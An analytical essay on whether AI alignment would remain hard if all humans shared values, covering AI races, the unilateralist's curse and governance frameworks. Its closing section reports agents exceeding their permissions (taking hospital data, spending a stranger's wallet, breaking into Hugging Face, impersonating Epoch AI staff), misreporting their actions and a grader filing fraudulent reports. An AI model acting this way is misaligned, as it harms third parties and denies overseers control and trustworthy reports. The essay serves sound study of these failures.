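These judges were not people, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult requests, so human readers might agree more often in ordinary use. But the result shows that judges can read the same text and still reach different verdicts. If all humans shared the same values, human raters could settle unclear cases by their common view of which outcome was better, but the text would be no clearer to a model trained on it. One person could also write two principles, believe in both, and discover that they conflict only when a user asks for that paragraph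 about the cloud.

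## Rivalry and coordination among the people who control AI systems

People who share one AI system have to combine their preferences. People with separate systems can instead ignore each other's wishes and compete, and they may harm each other or bystanders. If everyone shared the same values, they would have much less reason to compete, but they could still interfere with each other's efforts.

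### One or many people, one or many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify the ways people hand tasks to AI by the number of people and the number of systems, with the people first:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Single/single | A novelist uses a chatbot to edit her book |
| Single/multi | A farmer runs a fleet of harvesting robots |
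| Multi/single | A family shares a household robot |
| Multi/multi | Rival banks run trading programs in the same market |

A "single" person can also be an institution whose members are united enough for an AI system to treat them as one person.

Critch and Krueger doubt that a powerful system would stay in the single/single category for long. Outsiders would want a share of control, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also sell copies, and other groups would try to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this prediction the multiplicity thesis.

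Under full agreement, humanity would come close to being a single person in this scheme. Nobody would need a share of control to protect their own interests, and the creators' aims would not conflict. People would still make copies of AI systems, because copies would still be useful. Full agreement would therefore mostly turn multi/multi cases into single/multi ones, with many systems serving one ranking. People would still know and believe different things, though, so treating them as one person overstates their unity.

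### Whether commerce will solve the single-person case

In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said that making an AI system do what one person or company wants is "not going to be neglected, because it's so profitable". For the same reason, he expected companies to work on making products robust to new situations. He thought companies had little reason in 2020 to make their systems easier to understand, but that doing so would probably become profitable within about ten years.

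Critch was more worried about problems that no company profits from solving, such as getting systems with different owners to cooperate across borders, where no regulator has authority over all of them. Such problems persist partly because people can benefit from actions whose harms fall mostly on others. They also persist because responsibility can be divided among so many people that nobody acts. He gave the example of a patient who receives a huge bill because nobody checked that her insurance covered the appointment. The doctor, the administrators and the insurer all wanted her to get care, but none of them was clearly responsible for checking.

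Critch expects companies to deal with much of the single/single case (one person, one AI system) in the course of business. That case is roughly what would remain of the alignment problem if everyone agreed, so if he is right, disagreement could account for most of the problem.

One objection is that progress on the single/single case also helps with the other cases. If aligned systems become cheap and work well, a company gains less by releasing a misaligned one. Firms and governments already act for large groups of people, so a method that aligns a system with one person might let a government align a system with its policies. The remaining problem would be the old one of making governments represent their citizens. But a small group could still use a well-aligned system to take power, and better alignment would give that group no reason to share it.

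Another objection is that many stories of AI catastrophe require two failures: the systems pursue the wrong goals, and companies keep deploying them despite the warning signs. Preventing either failure would make the catastrophe much less likely. On this view, people who fully agreed could avoid catastrophe without solving the technical problem, because they would find it easier to stop deploying the systems.

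Critch and Krueger leave open whether people would manage to coordinate without new technical methods. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a reason for optimism, because countries agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing traders' algorithms contributed to a sudden fall in the American stock market, as a reason for pessimism. They recommend preparing for the possibility that people will need new methods to coordinate.

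So far, Critch has been right that companies would not neglect the single/single problem. They now spend heavily on making models do what customers ask. But METR still finds reward hacking in their models, so they have not solved the problem.

Commercial pressure probably works best at correcting faults that customers notice. Customers will complain about a program that crashes, but they may pay for one that only seems to work and return to the same supplier. The commercial incentive is therefore weakest where people can't check the work, which is also where full agreement on values helps least.

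### Harming others on purpose

If everyone ranked outcomes the same way, deliberate misuse of AI would largely end. A fraudster uses AI to rob people because he would rather have their money than let them keep it. If his victims shared his ranking, he would want the money only if they wanted him to have it too.

The technical problem of deciding which questions an AI system should answer would also be easier without malicious users. Developers could allow many questions that their systems now have to refuse. Großmann describes a small group of hackers who can break into familiar systems but would give up on an unfamiliar one. An AI system might help them by explaining how the unfamiliar system works, interpreting its logs and adapting some existing code. Each request could be acceptable in isolation, but together the answers might make the attack possible. Großmann also cites a mathematical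 result showing that if a system can't tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the first group also helps the second.

Harm that people accept as a side effect would become rarer too. Critch's example is pollution. Suppose a flight is worth 10 to Alice but harms each of 100 people, including her, by 1. She gains 9 by flying, while the group as a whole has a net loss of 90. If she shared a ranking that counted everybody equally, she would stay at home, provided she knew about the damage. Sharing the ranking wouldn't give her that knowledge.

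Accidents would also continue if everyone shared the same values, because a laboratory can leak a virus that everyone wants to contain. Genetic evidence suggests that the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 came from a research laboratory, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

### Racing to build the first powerful system

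Developers who compete to finish first may skimp on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analyse this with a simple model:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins and builds its AI.
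4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1, and doesn't care who wins if e is 0. The disaster can be less severe than human extinction. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, points out that it could be an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology, as long as all firms suffer equally.

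Armstrong and colleagues calculate what happens when each team makes its best choice given what the others do. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

s = μ / (en),

or complete safety if that is more than 1. More enmity and more teams both make this number smaller. A larger μ makes it bigger, because skill then matters more to winning and cutting corners matters less.

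The result also depends on what the teams know. With two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity e | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities known to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 33% | 0% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. With full agreement, enmity (e) would be 0, because a rival's successful AI would serve the same ranking as one's own. The risk then disappears in two of the three columns.

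The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. As enmity approaches zero, a team with capability x still chooses a safety level close to x, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. A strong team that took more precautions would risk losing to a weaker, more reckless one, so it skips some even though it hardly cares who wins. But if enmity is exactly zero, it is also stable for every team to choose complete safety, since no team could do better by changing its choice. Teams that wanted the same thing could also tell each other their capabilities or merge.

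However, the teams would have to know that they shared the same values. A team that wrongly believed its rival had different values would race as if e were high.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a small lead only makes winning more likely. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. They also consider races in which the loser runs risky tests too. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because its own care removes only part of the danger. In the case where neither side knows its capability, this multiplies the level of safety by

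1 − η(1 − γ),

where η is the enmity and γ is the winner's share of the effect on safety. If both sides matter equally and enmity is at its maximum, they take half as many precautions as before. As enmity approaches zero, this reduction disappears.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a catastrophe alone may not stop a race to deploy AI. In its model, everyone suffers the same catastrophe, so the harm, however large, cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. This would not hold if waiting made the catastrophe less likely, so the result is strongest when each developer thinks that someone else will go ahead anyway. Full agreement on values, by contrast, would remove the reward for deploying first.

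*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a developer's or country's interest, even when its rivals have different values. It claims that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, some races come from poor judgement as well as conflicting values, and people with identical values could make similar errors.

### Good intentions and different estimates

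Suppose ten laboratories are each considering a project that would in fact do harm. They all care only about the common good, but each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging the project as beneficial, and any one of them can start it alone. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

When several people can each take a harmful action alone, it happens if even one of them wrongly judges it to be worthwhile. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N people independently has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 2020.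 If 72 laboratories faced the same decision, each with a 5% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one would make it is about 98%.

These figures are too high if the laboratories tend to make the same mistakes, which is probable since they read the same papers. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 5%, but any independence between their errors would raise it.

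The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one participant can block something good. Suppose a treaty would benefit everyone but takes effect only if ten countries all sign it, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it as harmful. The treaty then has about a 40% chance of failing.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies, two of which are sharing information and demanding stronger evidence. The laboratories can share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. Each can also demand stronger evidence before going ahead, because its decision to do so changes the outcome only if all the others have decided against the project. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should go ahead if the project looks better than doing nothing, but when four people can each act, each should do so only if they estimate the project's value at more than one standard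 deviation above zero.

The third remedy is to let the group decide, even if some members still disagree. If the ten laboratories voted and their errors were independent, the chance that a majority of six or more would wrongly support the project would be about three in a million. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. At a conference in February 1975, they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

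Shared values would make all of these remedies easier. A laboratory would have less reason to suspect that a rival's warning was a trick to slow it down, and it could let the group decide without giving up anything it valued. But people with the same values can still draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and some evidence is too dangerous to share.

Some people think the curse is a smaller problem than it sounds. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect all agents, because rational ones would take it into account. That is the second remedy, and it works if everyone knows roughly how many others face the same choice and allows for their own errors, but people often don't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam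 War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that a rule against acting alone might have done more harm than good in the past, but they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were often too deferential for other reasons. The record of acting alone is also less reassuring when the results can't be undone. For example, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

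### Why a shared goal isn't enough for a team

People can fail to coordinate even when they all understand the goal correctly. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied what they called teams, groups whose members have one objective but different information. Team theory is the study of what each member should find out, what they should tell each other, and what rule each should follow when communication takes time or other resources.

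Two lifeboat captains can both want to save as many people as possible and still save fewer than they could. Suppose one sinking ship has ten passengers and another has six, and each lifeboat can rescue everyone from one ship. If the captains can't talk and each heads for the larger ship, they save ten people instead of sixteen. They could agree in advance that one always goes north and the other south. That rule would save all sixteen here, but it would waste a lifeboat on a day when only the northern ship needed help and it needed both lifeboats. A radio would let the captains choose where to go each time, if they had time to use it.

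The two captains need a plan and a way to share what they know, not better values. Many AI systems that all served the same ranking would need the same things.

Großmann argues that aligned systems don't necessarily form an aligned group. In one study he cites, researchers gave AI agents a shared cooperative objective, but when the agents could talk privately, they sometimes pursued conflicting goals and the group did worse. In another, which used models trained to follow Claude's constitution, organisations of several models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. In a third study, agents' tendency to conform could push a whole population towards the opposite of the position each agent held by default.

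The study of agents with a shared objective is closest to the case of full agreement, because the group did badly even though no one gave its members different goals. But as Großmann acknowledges, none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the group may have exposed faults that each agent already had. METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face suggests this can happen. One agent recognised that the attack went beyond the intended scope of its task, but continued partly because its "peers" were "doing it".

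Perfectly aligned systems could still cause harm when many people use them at once. Großmann points out that public institutions rely on the effort it takes to submit a comment or an application to limit how many they receive. If AI makes submitting easy, people could overwhelm an office with requests that are each reasonable. People who shared the same values would all want the office to keep working, and would willingly submit fewer requests if they foresaw the problem. But each person's AI assistant might not detect it, because it would have information only about that person's request.

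### How rivalry makes the technical problem worse

Rivalry can also make people rush technical work that would be hard anyway. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government favoured speed partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

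The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2026 that all AI development should stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem. Critics of much milder regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. If all humans shared the same values, that objection would be much weaker, because it wouldn't matter which country or company was ahead. Developers would also have less reason to be secretive. Racing tends to encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to discuss the risks.

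The model of Armstrong and colleagues can show how haste and technical difficulty combine. The original version assumes that a team with complete precautions never causes a disaster. If even the most careful team succeeds only 70% of the time, because nobody fully understands how to align the system, then a winner with safety level s succeeds with probability 0.7s. Every team's expected payoff falls by the same proportion, so the teams make the same choices as before.

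With two teams that know each other's capabilities, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the winner's average safety level is one third. The risk of disaster is

1 − 0.7 × 1/3 ≈ 77%.

Without enmity, the teams would take every precaution and the risk would fall to 30%. Rivalry would account for most of the danger in this example, even though it did not cause the technical problem. If researchers solved the technical problem but the rivalry continued, the risk would still be 67%.

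The figure of 70% is invented, and a different one would change how much rivalry matters. If even the most careful team succeeded only 5% of the time, ending the rivalry would lower the risk from about 98% to 95%. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view. People who expect careful work to succeed fairly often should therefore think rivalry matters a great deal.

Full agreement might not make everyone patient, either. People who all valued curing diseases might all accept more risk to get powerful AI sooner. They would at least be weighing that risk against benefits they all wanted, and they could slow down together if they thought the risk was too high.

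## Whether the technical question can be separated from the question of whose values

The comparisons so far depend on removing disagreement from a problem and examining what is left. This works only if the technical question can be separated from the question of whose values to use. Some researchers doubt that it can, because the way people build a system affects which values it can have, and the values they choose affect how hard it is to build.

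### Adding the values later

Gabriel uses the term "simple thesis" for the view that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people choose later. Some who accept it conclude that the philosophical questions can wait. Gabriel doubts the thesis because training methods may suit some values better than others.

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward, much as an act utilitarian tries to choose the action that produces the most happiness. The method suits rights less well, since they rule out treating a person in certain ways however much others would gain.

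Suppose a hospital robot earns 1 point for each delivery and loses P points if it knocks someone over. If knocking someone over would allow D extra deliveries, the robot does better by doing so whenever

D > P.

Raising P makes this rarer but never rules it out. To respect a right, the robot would have to choose only among plans in which it knocks nobody over. Researchers have methods for training systems under constraints like this, but Gabriel notes that someone has to specify the constraints fully in advance, and that the systems tend to respect them only approximately.

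Gabriel presented this as a possibility in 2020. He also thought theories that require an agent to understand reasons, such as Kant's, were well beyond most systems at the time. That second claim is less convincing now that language models can discuss reasons at length and developers write principles for them in ordinary language. But developers still use rewards and penalties to train models on those principles, so the robot's problem remains.

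If Gabriel is right, the difficulty of alignment under full agreement would depend on which values people shared. Existing methods might suit people fairly well if everyone were a utilitarian, but engineers would have a harder job if everyone believed in strict rights, even though people would agree just as fully.

### Obeying a person or doing her good

The choice of target also affects how hard it is to check whether an AI has met it. Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant to cancel all her appointments this week. If the target is her instructions, a developer can check the result in a minute by looking at her calendar. If the target is her well-being, success depends on whether a week of rest does her more good than the physiotherapy she misses. The developer might need months to find out, and would have to decide how to weigh rest against health. Gabriel points out that nobody can observe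 well-being directly, though researchers can collect evidence about what makes people's lives go well.

Obedience is easier to measure, but an obedient system can still go wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles and scored highly without finishing the race. To avoid taking people too literally, a system has to understand what they mean, and Gabriel thinks this may require a thorough grasp of their language, culture and institutions. A system that works much faster than people can direct it also has to make many decisions without instructions.

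Disagreement may influence which target developers choose. A company whose customers disagree about how to live has a reason to sell an assistant that does what each of them asks. If they all agreed, the company might try to promote their well-being instead, which is a harder technical problem. Gabriel distinguishes between a minimalist aim, keeping AI within some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, and a maximalist aim, finding and following the best scheme. Full agreement would make the maximalist aim more tempting, but well-being would still be just as hard to measure.

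### Whether safety depends on human values

Another argument against the simple thesis is that nobody can define safe behaviour without human values. That would be a problem for researchers who hope first to get a very powerful AI system to copy a strawberry without doing anything drastic, and then to teach it human values.

Any system that acts in the world has side effects, even if it only orders materials. It has to avoid large or dangerous ones, but people don't judge an effect's size by how much matter it moves. A tiny change in the Earth's balance could noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years, and hardly anyone would mind. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if only mass counted. The system therefore needs human values to determine which effects to avoid.

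An AI system clearly needs some human values, but it may not need all of them. A new personal assistant doesn't know all her employer's preferences, but she knows roughly what people find unacceptable and asks when she is unsure. An AI system might learn such norms from videos or text, and do nothing when every option looks bad. People who think it needs most human values reply that almost every action involves trade-offs, so even making a cup of tea safely could require most of them. They also worry about choices so unfamiliar that a person's answer would depend on how the system asked the question.

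Even if the defenders are right, the argument connects technical work to human values, not to disagreement about them. To copy a strawberry safely, a system mostly needs values that hardly anyone disputes, such as keeping people alive, so full agreement would change little here.

### Three sources of misalignment

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) starts from the economics of delegation, as Korinek and Balwit do. He argues that misalignment arises along three axes. The last column of the table adds how full agreement would affect each axis.

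| Axis | What goes wrong | Under full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The system pursues a proxy that differs from the real goal | Remains |
| Information | People can't observe, understand or check what the system does | Mostly remains |
| Principals | The system serves some people at the expense of others | Conflicts over values disappear |

His main example is software that predicts where crime will happen. The police want to reduce crime, but the software can't observe future crime, so it learns from records of past arrests. These records partly measure where the police have been. Areas with heavy policing produce more arrests, so the software sends more officers there, and they make still more arrests. The residents are most affected but have the least power to correct the software.

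LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a matter of governance and that engineering alone can't solve it. He wants institutions to decide which goals systems may pursue, to require audits and incident reports, and to let affected people challenge decisions.

If everyone in the city shared the same values, arrests would still be a poor measure of crime, and the software would make the same predictions from the same records. Someone would still have to notice the problem, although the police would want to correct it as much as the residents did and would have no reason to dismiss their complaints.

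LaCroix considers a more limited kind of agreement, in which people disagree about values but agree on a fair process for choosing an AI system's objectives. He thinks this would reduce conflict over whose interests count, but would leave people with imperfect proxies and systems they can't properly oversee. The same reasoning applies if people agree on the values themselves, so his framework supports the view that much of the problem would remain.

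Governance would remain useful too. Some information is missing because companies keep their data and designs secret, and shared values would give them less reason to do so. Other information is missing because nobody can interpret a network with billions of parameters. Auditors could help with both problems, though they would mostly look for mistakes instead of abuses.

LaCroix also expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, people use them in more settings, and they affect a wider variety of people. Full agreement on values would help mainly with the last of these. He contrasts general systems with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which has a narrow target and few people with a direct stake in it. But AlphaFold's objective is also easy to state precisely, so we can't tell from its success how much the lack of conflict helped.

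### Safety and the people who use a system

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies lessons from system safety, a field in which engineers have studied accidents in automated systems for decades. On this approach, developers can't make an AI system safe by changing the model alone. They also have to consider who uses it, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. They would have to do this even if everyone shared the same values, just as an airline needs checklists and maintenance rules even though nobody on board wants the plane to crash.

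In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues that technical work in any field, including alignment, can fail to help humanity depending on how people apply it. For example, an assistant that does exactly what its user intends will also help a user who is building a dangerous AI, and tools for understanding models can help developers build more powerful ones sooner. To know whether an advance will make people safer, researchers need some idea of who will use it and how.

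This argument concerns whether technical success would be good for people, not how difficult it would be to achieve. If everyone shared the same values, deliberate misuse would largely end, and researchers could worry less about what users want. But a well-meaning team could still use an obedient assistant to build something they wrongly believed was safe, so researchers would still have to consider users' beliefs.

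### Disputes that are partly about facts

People who argue about alignment sometimes have different technical aims. Tushita Jha, Rory Svarc and Mateusz Bagiński describe three in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026). Some researchers want systems that reliably do the tasks people give them. Others want to prevent systems from worsening social problems such as discrimination or misinformation. A third group wants to prevent powerful systems from pursuing harmful goals and escaping human control.

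These aims can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false claims makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation. It also makes the model more competent, and a more competent model might be better at evading oversight, which could worry someone who fears an AI takeover.

Jha and colleagues argue that this disagreement is at least partly about facts, though it can look like a clash of values. They infer that researchers who prefer other aims must find an AI takeover implausible, because almost nobody wants one. People with identical values could also disagree about how plausible a takeover is.

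The inference is a little too strong. Two researchers might both put the chance of a takeover at 1% and still disagree about how much present harm to accept to reduce it. Jha and colleagues also acknowledge that factual disagreements can be mixed up with disagreements about values, such as what counts as a good method for studying a future risk. But if a large part of the dispute is factual, full agreement on values would not settle which technical problem researchers should work on first.

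### A fixed target in a changing world

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a fixed specification of human values is not enough to keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous. He includes reward functions, written principles and preferences learned from data. His argument has three premises:

- Facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose.
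- Human values are plural, and there is often no common scale for comparing them.
- An AI system changes the world it works in, so a fixed description of values will stop fitting that world.

Each problem has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine each other. Developers can collect more data about people's choices, but the data will reflect conflicting values. They can give a system several objectives without putting them on one scale, but the meaning of those objectives will shift as the system changes the world. They can keep collecting new data, but people will express their new choices in old concepts.

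If everyone shared the same values, developers would no longer have to average the judgements of raters with incompatible values, but this would remove only part of the problem of plural values. Spizzirri takes the premise that values are plural from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality can conflict with no common measure to settle the matter. One person can face that conflict alone, so it would disappear only if the shared ranking of values were complete. Two of the three clashes between remedies would then disappear as well, because both depend on plural values.

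The remaining clash is about new data and old concepts. Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant trained to get users' consent before it takes important actions. At first, consent means explicit approval. Later, users become so attached to the assistant that they approve things they would once have refused. The original training did not distinguish approval from approval free of manipulation. People with the same complete ranking would agree about which of these mattered, but the assistant might keep seeking mere approval until somebody noticed the difference.

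Spizzirri does not claim to have proved that a fixed specification can never work, and he accepts that one is often adequate for a narrow tool that people monitor. He proposes building systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people, but says it is an open question whether anyone can do this.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, also compares alignment to marriage and parenting, which people have to keep working at because everyone involved keeps changing. One reader replied that a system able to do that work reliably would count as a solution. Whoever is right, people who share the same values now may still have to renegotiate as they change.

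### What the thought experiment can isolate

We can ask how hard alignment would be if everyone shared the same values, even if people will never stop disagreeing. Physicists similarly work out how a ball would move without friction, although no real surface is frictionless. The thought experiment only requires us to distinguish the axes in LaCroix's framework. He says they have "analytical separability, not empirical independence", meaning that we can distinguish them although they affect each other in practice.

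Researchers also remove disagreement from real experiments, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model and Langosco and colleagues did with CoinRun. Gabriel would be right to say that somebody had to choose the objectives, so the experiments still involved questions of value. But the objectives stayed the same throughout, so disagreement about them can't explain the failures.

But when causes interact, it may be impossible to say what share of a problem is due to each. The earlier example of two teams racing to build AI, which used an invented success rate, shows why.

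| | Technical problem remains | Technical problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum rivalry | 77% risk | 67% risk |
| No rivalry | 30% risk | 0% risk |

In this example, ending the rivalry between the teams lowers the risk by 47 percentage points if the technical problem remains, but by 67 points if researchers have already solved it. Solving the technical problem lowers the risk by only 10 points while the teams are rivals, but by 30 points once they are not. So there is no single figure for how much of the risk comes from rivalry, but ending the rivalry alone would leave a risk of 30%.

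That answer still depends on what the AI is meant to be aligned with, as Gabriel's criticism of the simple thesis suggests. Even if everyone agreed about what a good life was, careful engineers might succeed far more often at building an assistant that cancels appointments on request than at building one that improves its owner's life.

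## What failures of real systems show

Documented failures of AI systems often involve both technical faults and conflicts between people. A failure is technical if neither the developer nor anyone else affected wanted the behaviour, and it would have happened even if they had all shared the same values. If some people wanted the behaviour and others suffered from it, disagreement is at least part of the cause.

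As Großmann argues, the answers should depend on what people wanted before they knew the outcome. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what someone could have known beforehand. A company whose agent has just caused trouble has an incentive to say it never wanted that result, so the task it set and the permissions it gave are better evidence of what it wanted beforehand.

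| Case | Who wanted the behaviour | Would identical values have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: an update to GPT-4o makes ChatGPT flatter its users | Users, judging by their ratings, but probably not on reflection | Probably not |
| July 2025: the American government objects to political slant in AI models | People disagree about what counts as slant | Mostly |
| November 2025: Anthropic reports that spies have used Claude | The spies | Yes |
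| June 2026: an OpenAI model takes hospital data from a government website | Nobody | No |
| June 2026: an OpenAI model spends money from a wallet its testers hadn't given it | Nobody | No |
| July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody | Probably not |
| September 2026: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeds its authority | Nobody | No |
| October 2026: Gemini agents probe Epoch AI's website during a test | Nobody, but the testers told them never to give up | Only in part |
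| November 2026: OpenAI discloses that an agent wrote scripts to copy email secretly | Nobody | Possibly |

### Failures that nobody wanted

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI set up a web page to disclose misbehaviour by its agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counted 19 cases on the page by mid-October. In one, an internal model doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, after the site had at first blocked its request. In another, during a test, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not provided. In both cases, the model's written reasoning raised the question of whether the action was ethical, but the model went ahead. In the wallet case, the reasoning concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned".

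Neither case involved an obvious conflict between people. OpenAI had not authorised either action, and it had no apparent reason to want hospital statistics or a stranger's money. Another AI model scored the hospital task and didn't consistently treat the behaviour as a problem, so human values had little influence on the scoring either. On 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings from an evaluation. Even if all humans had the same values, developers would still have to get those values into the graders.

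In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) treats this as a misalignment incident, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts it among "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, so indifference to other companies can't explain why OpenAI failed to prevent the incident. OpenAI thinks earlier training that had reinforced similar cheating may have contributed.

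Full agreement on values might still have prevented this incident. The evaluation measured how well models could attack software, and developers care about that largely because some people would misuse the ability. If nobody were malicious, OpenAI would have had less reason to run the test. But a model with the same habits would probably have shown them in other work, as the model that took the hospital data did during an ordinary research task.

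OpenAI found safety problems in GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved it in September 2026, before its planned October launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing its tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

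Customers may disagree about how persistent or cautious an agent should be, but even a single customer wants both qualities. She would be annoyed if the agent asked her about every file, and more annoyed if it used an unsafe outside service without asking. If everyone had her values, OpenAI would know what balance to aim for, but it would still have to train a model that achieved it. And hardly any customer would want a false report of what the agent had done.

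### Failures that somebody wanted

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the targets wanted the group to have Claude's help. Shared values would have removed the group's motive for spying, just as they would remove a fraudster's motive for fraud.

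The campaign also exposed a technical weakness. The spies got Claude's help by pretending to do legitimate security work, and a model that reliably detected such lies would have refused. Claude would be no better at detecting them if all humans shared the same values, but the weakness would matter much less if nobody had a reason to deceive it.

Political slant is different because a model may do exactly what its developer intended and still anger people. In July 2025, the White House ordered federal agencies to buy only truthful, ideologically neutral language models. People disagree about what neutrality requires. They also disagree about what a chatbot should be allowed to write, such as erotica for adults who ask for it.

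Großmann gives an example of how early these choices arise. Researchers who wanted to remove bias from a language system's word associations broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the link between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to decide that the first link was a harmful stereotype and the second was part of what the word means. People with identical values would probably draw that line in the same place, but they could still get different results when checking for bias, because those also depend on which words and measures they use.

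### Cases that are harder to classify

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, ChatGPT began to praise its users excessively and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Users' ratings had favoured behaviour that many of them would not have endorsed on reflection.

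If everyone preferred honest criticism to flattery when they thought about it, but enjoyed flattery in the moment, they would all give a thumbs-up to the same flattering reply. Their ratings would agree perfectly and still mislead OpenAI about what they valued. So the problem was mainly that ratings were a poor proxy for users' values. A conflict of interest may have contributed, because a company can profit from pleasing its customers in ways they later regret. However, OpenAI had little to gain from flattery so obvious that users complained about it.

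The Gemini case began as a test by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, the company's researchers told agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon never to stop or give up. The agents had to find the official answers to some problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but the problems did not exist. About 40 agents turned to the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark. In three hours they sent it more than 36,000 requests and 487 messages, and some of the agents posed as Epoch AI employees. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents did not access any private data.

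Trajectory Labs says it never asked for intrusion or impersonation, but admits it should have asked Epoch AI for permission. The two organisations had different interests, since Trajectory Labs wanted a realistic test and Epoch AI had to deal with the traffic. If Trajectory Labs had cared about Epoch AI's work as much as its own, it might have thought to ask.

After hearing about the test, Epoch AI agreed that it could continue on a local copy of the website. The two organisations now wanted the same thing, but several agents kept looking for ways to reach the real site, so agreement between the people involved was not enough to redirect them. The agents may have been only obeying the order never to give up. If so, they misunderstood what the testers meant by their instructions, and identical human values would not have fixed that either.

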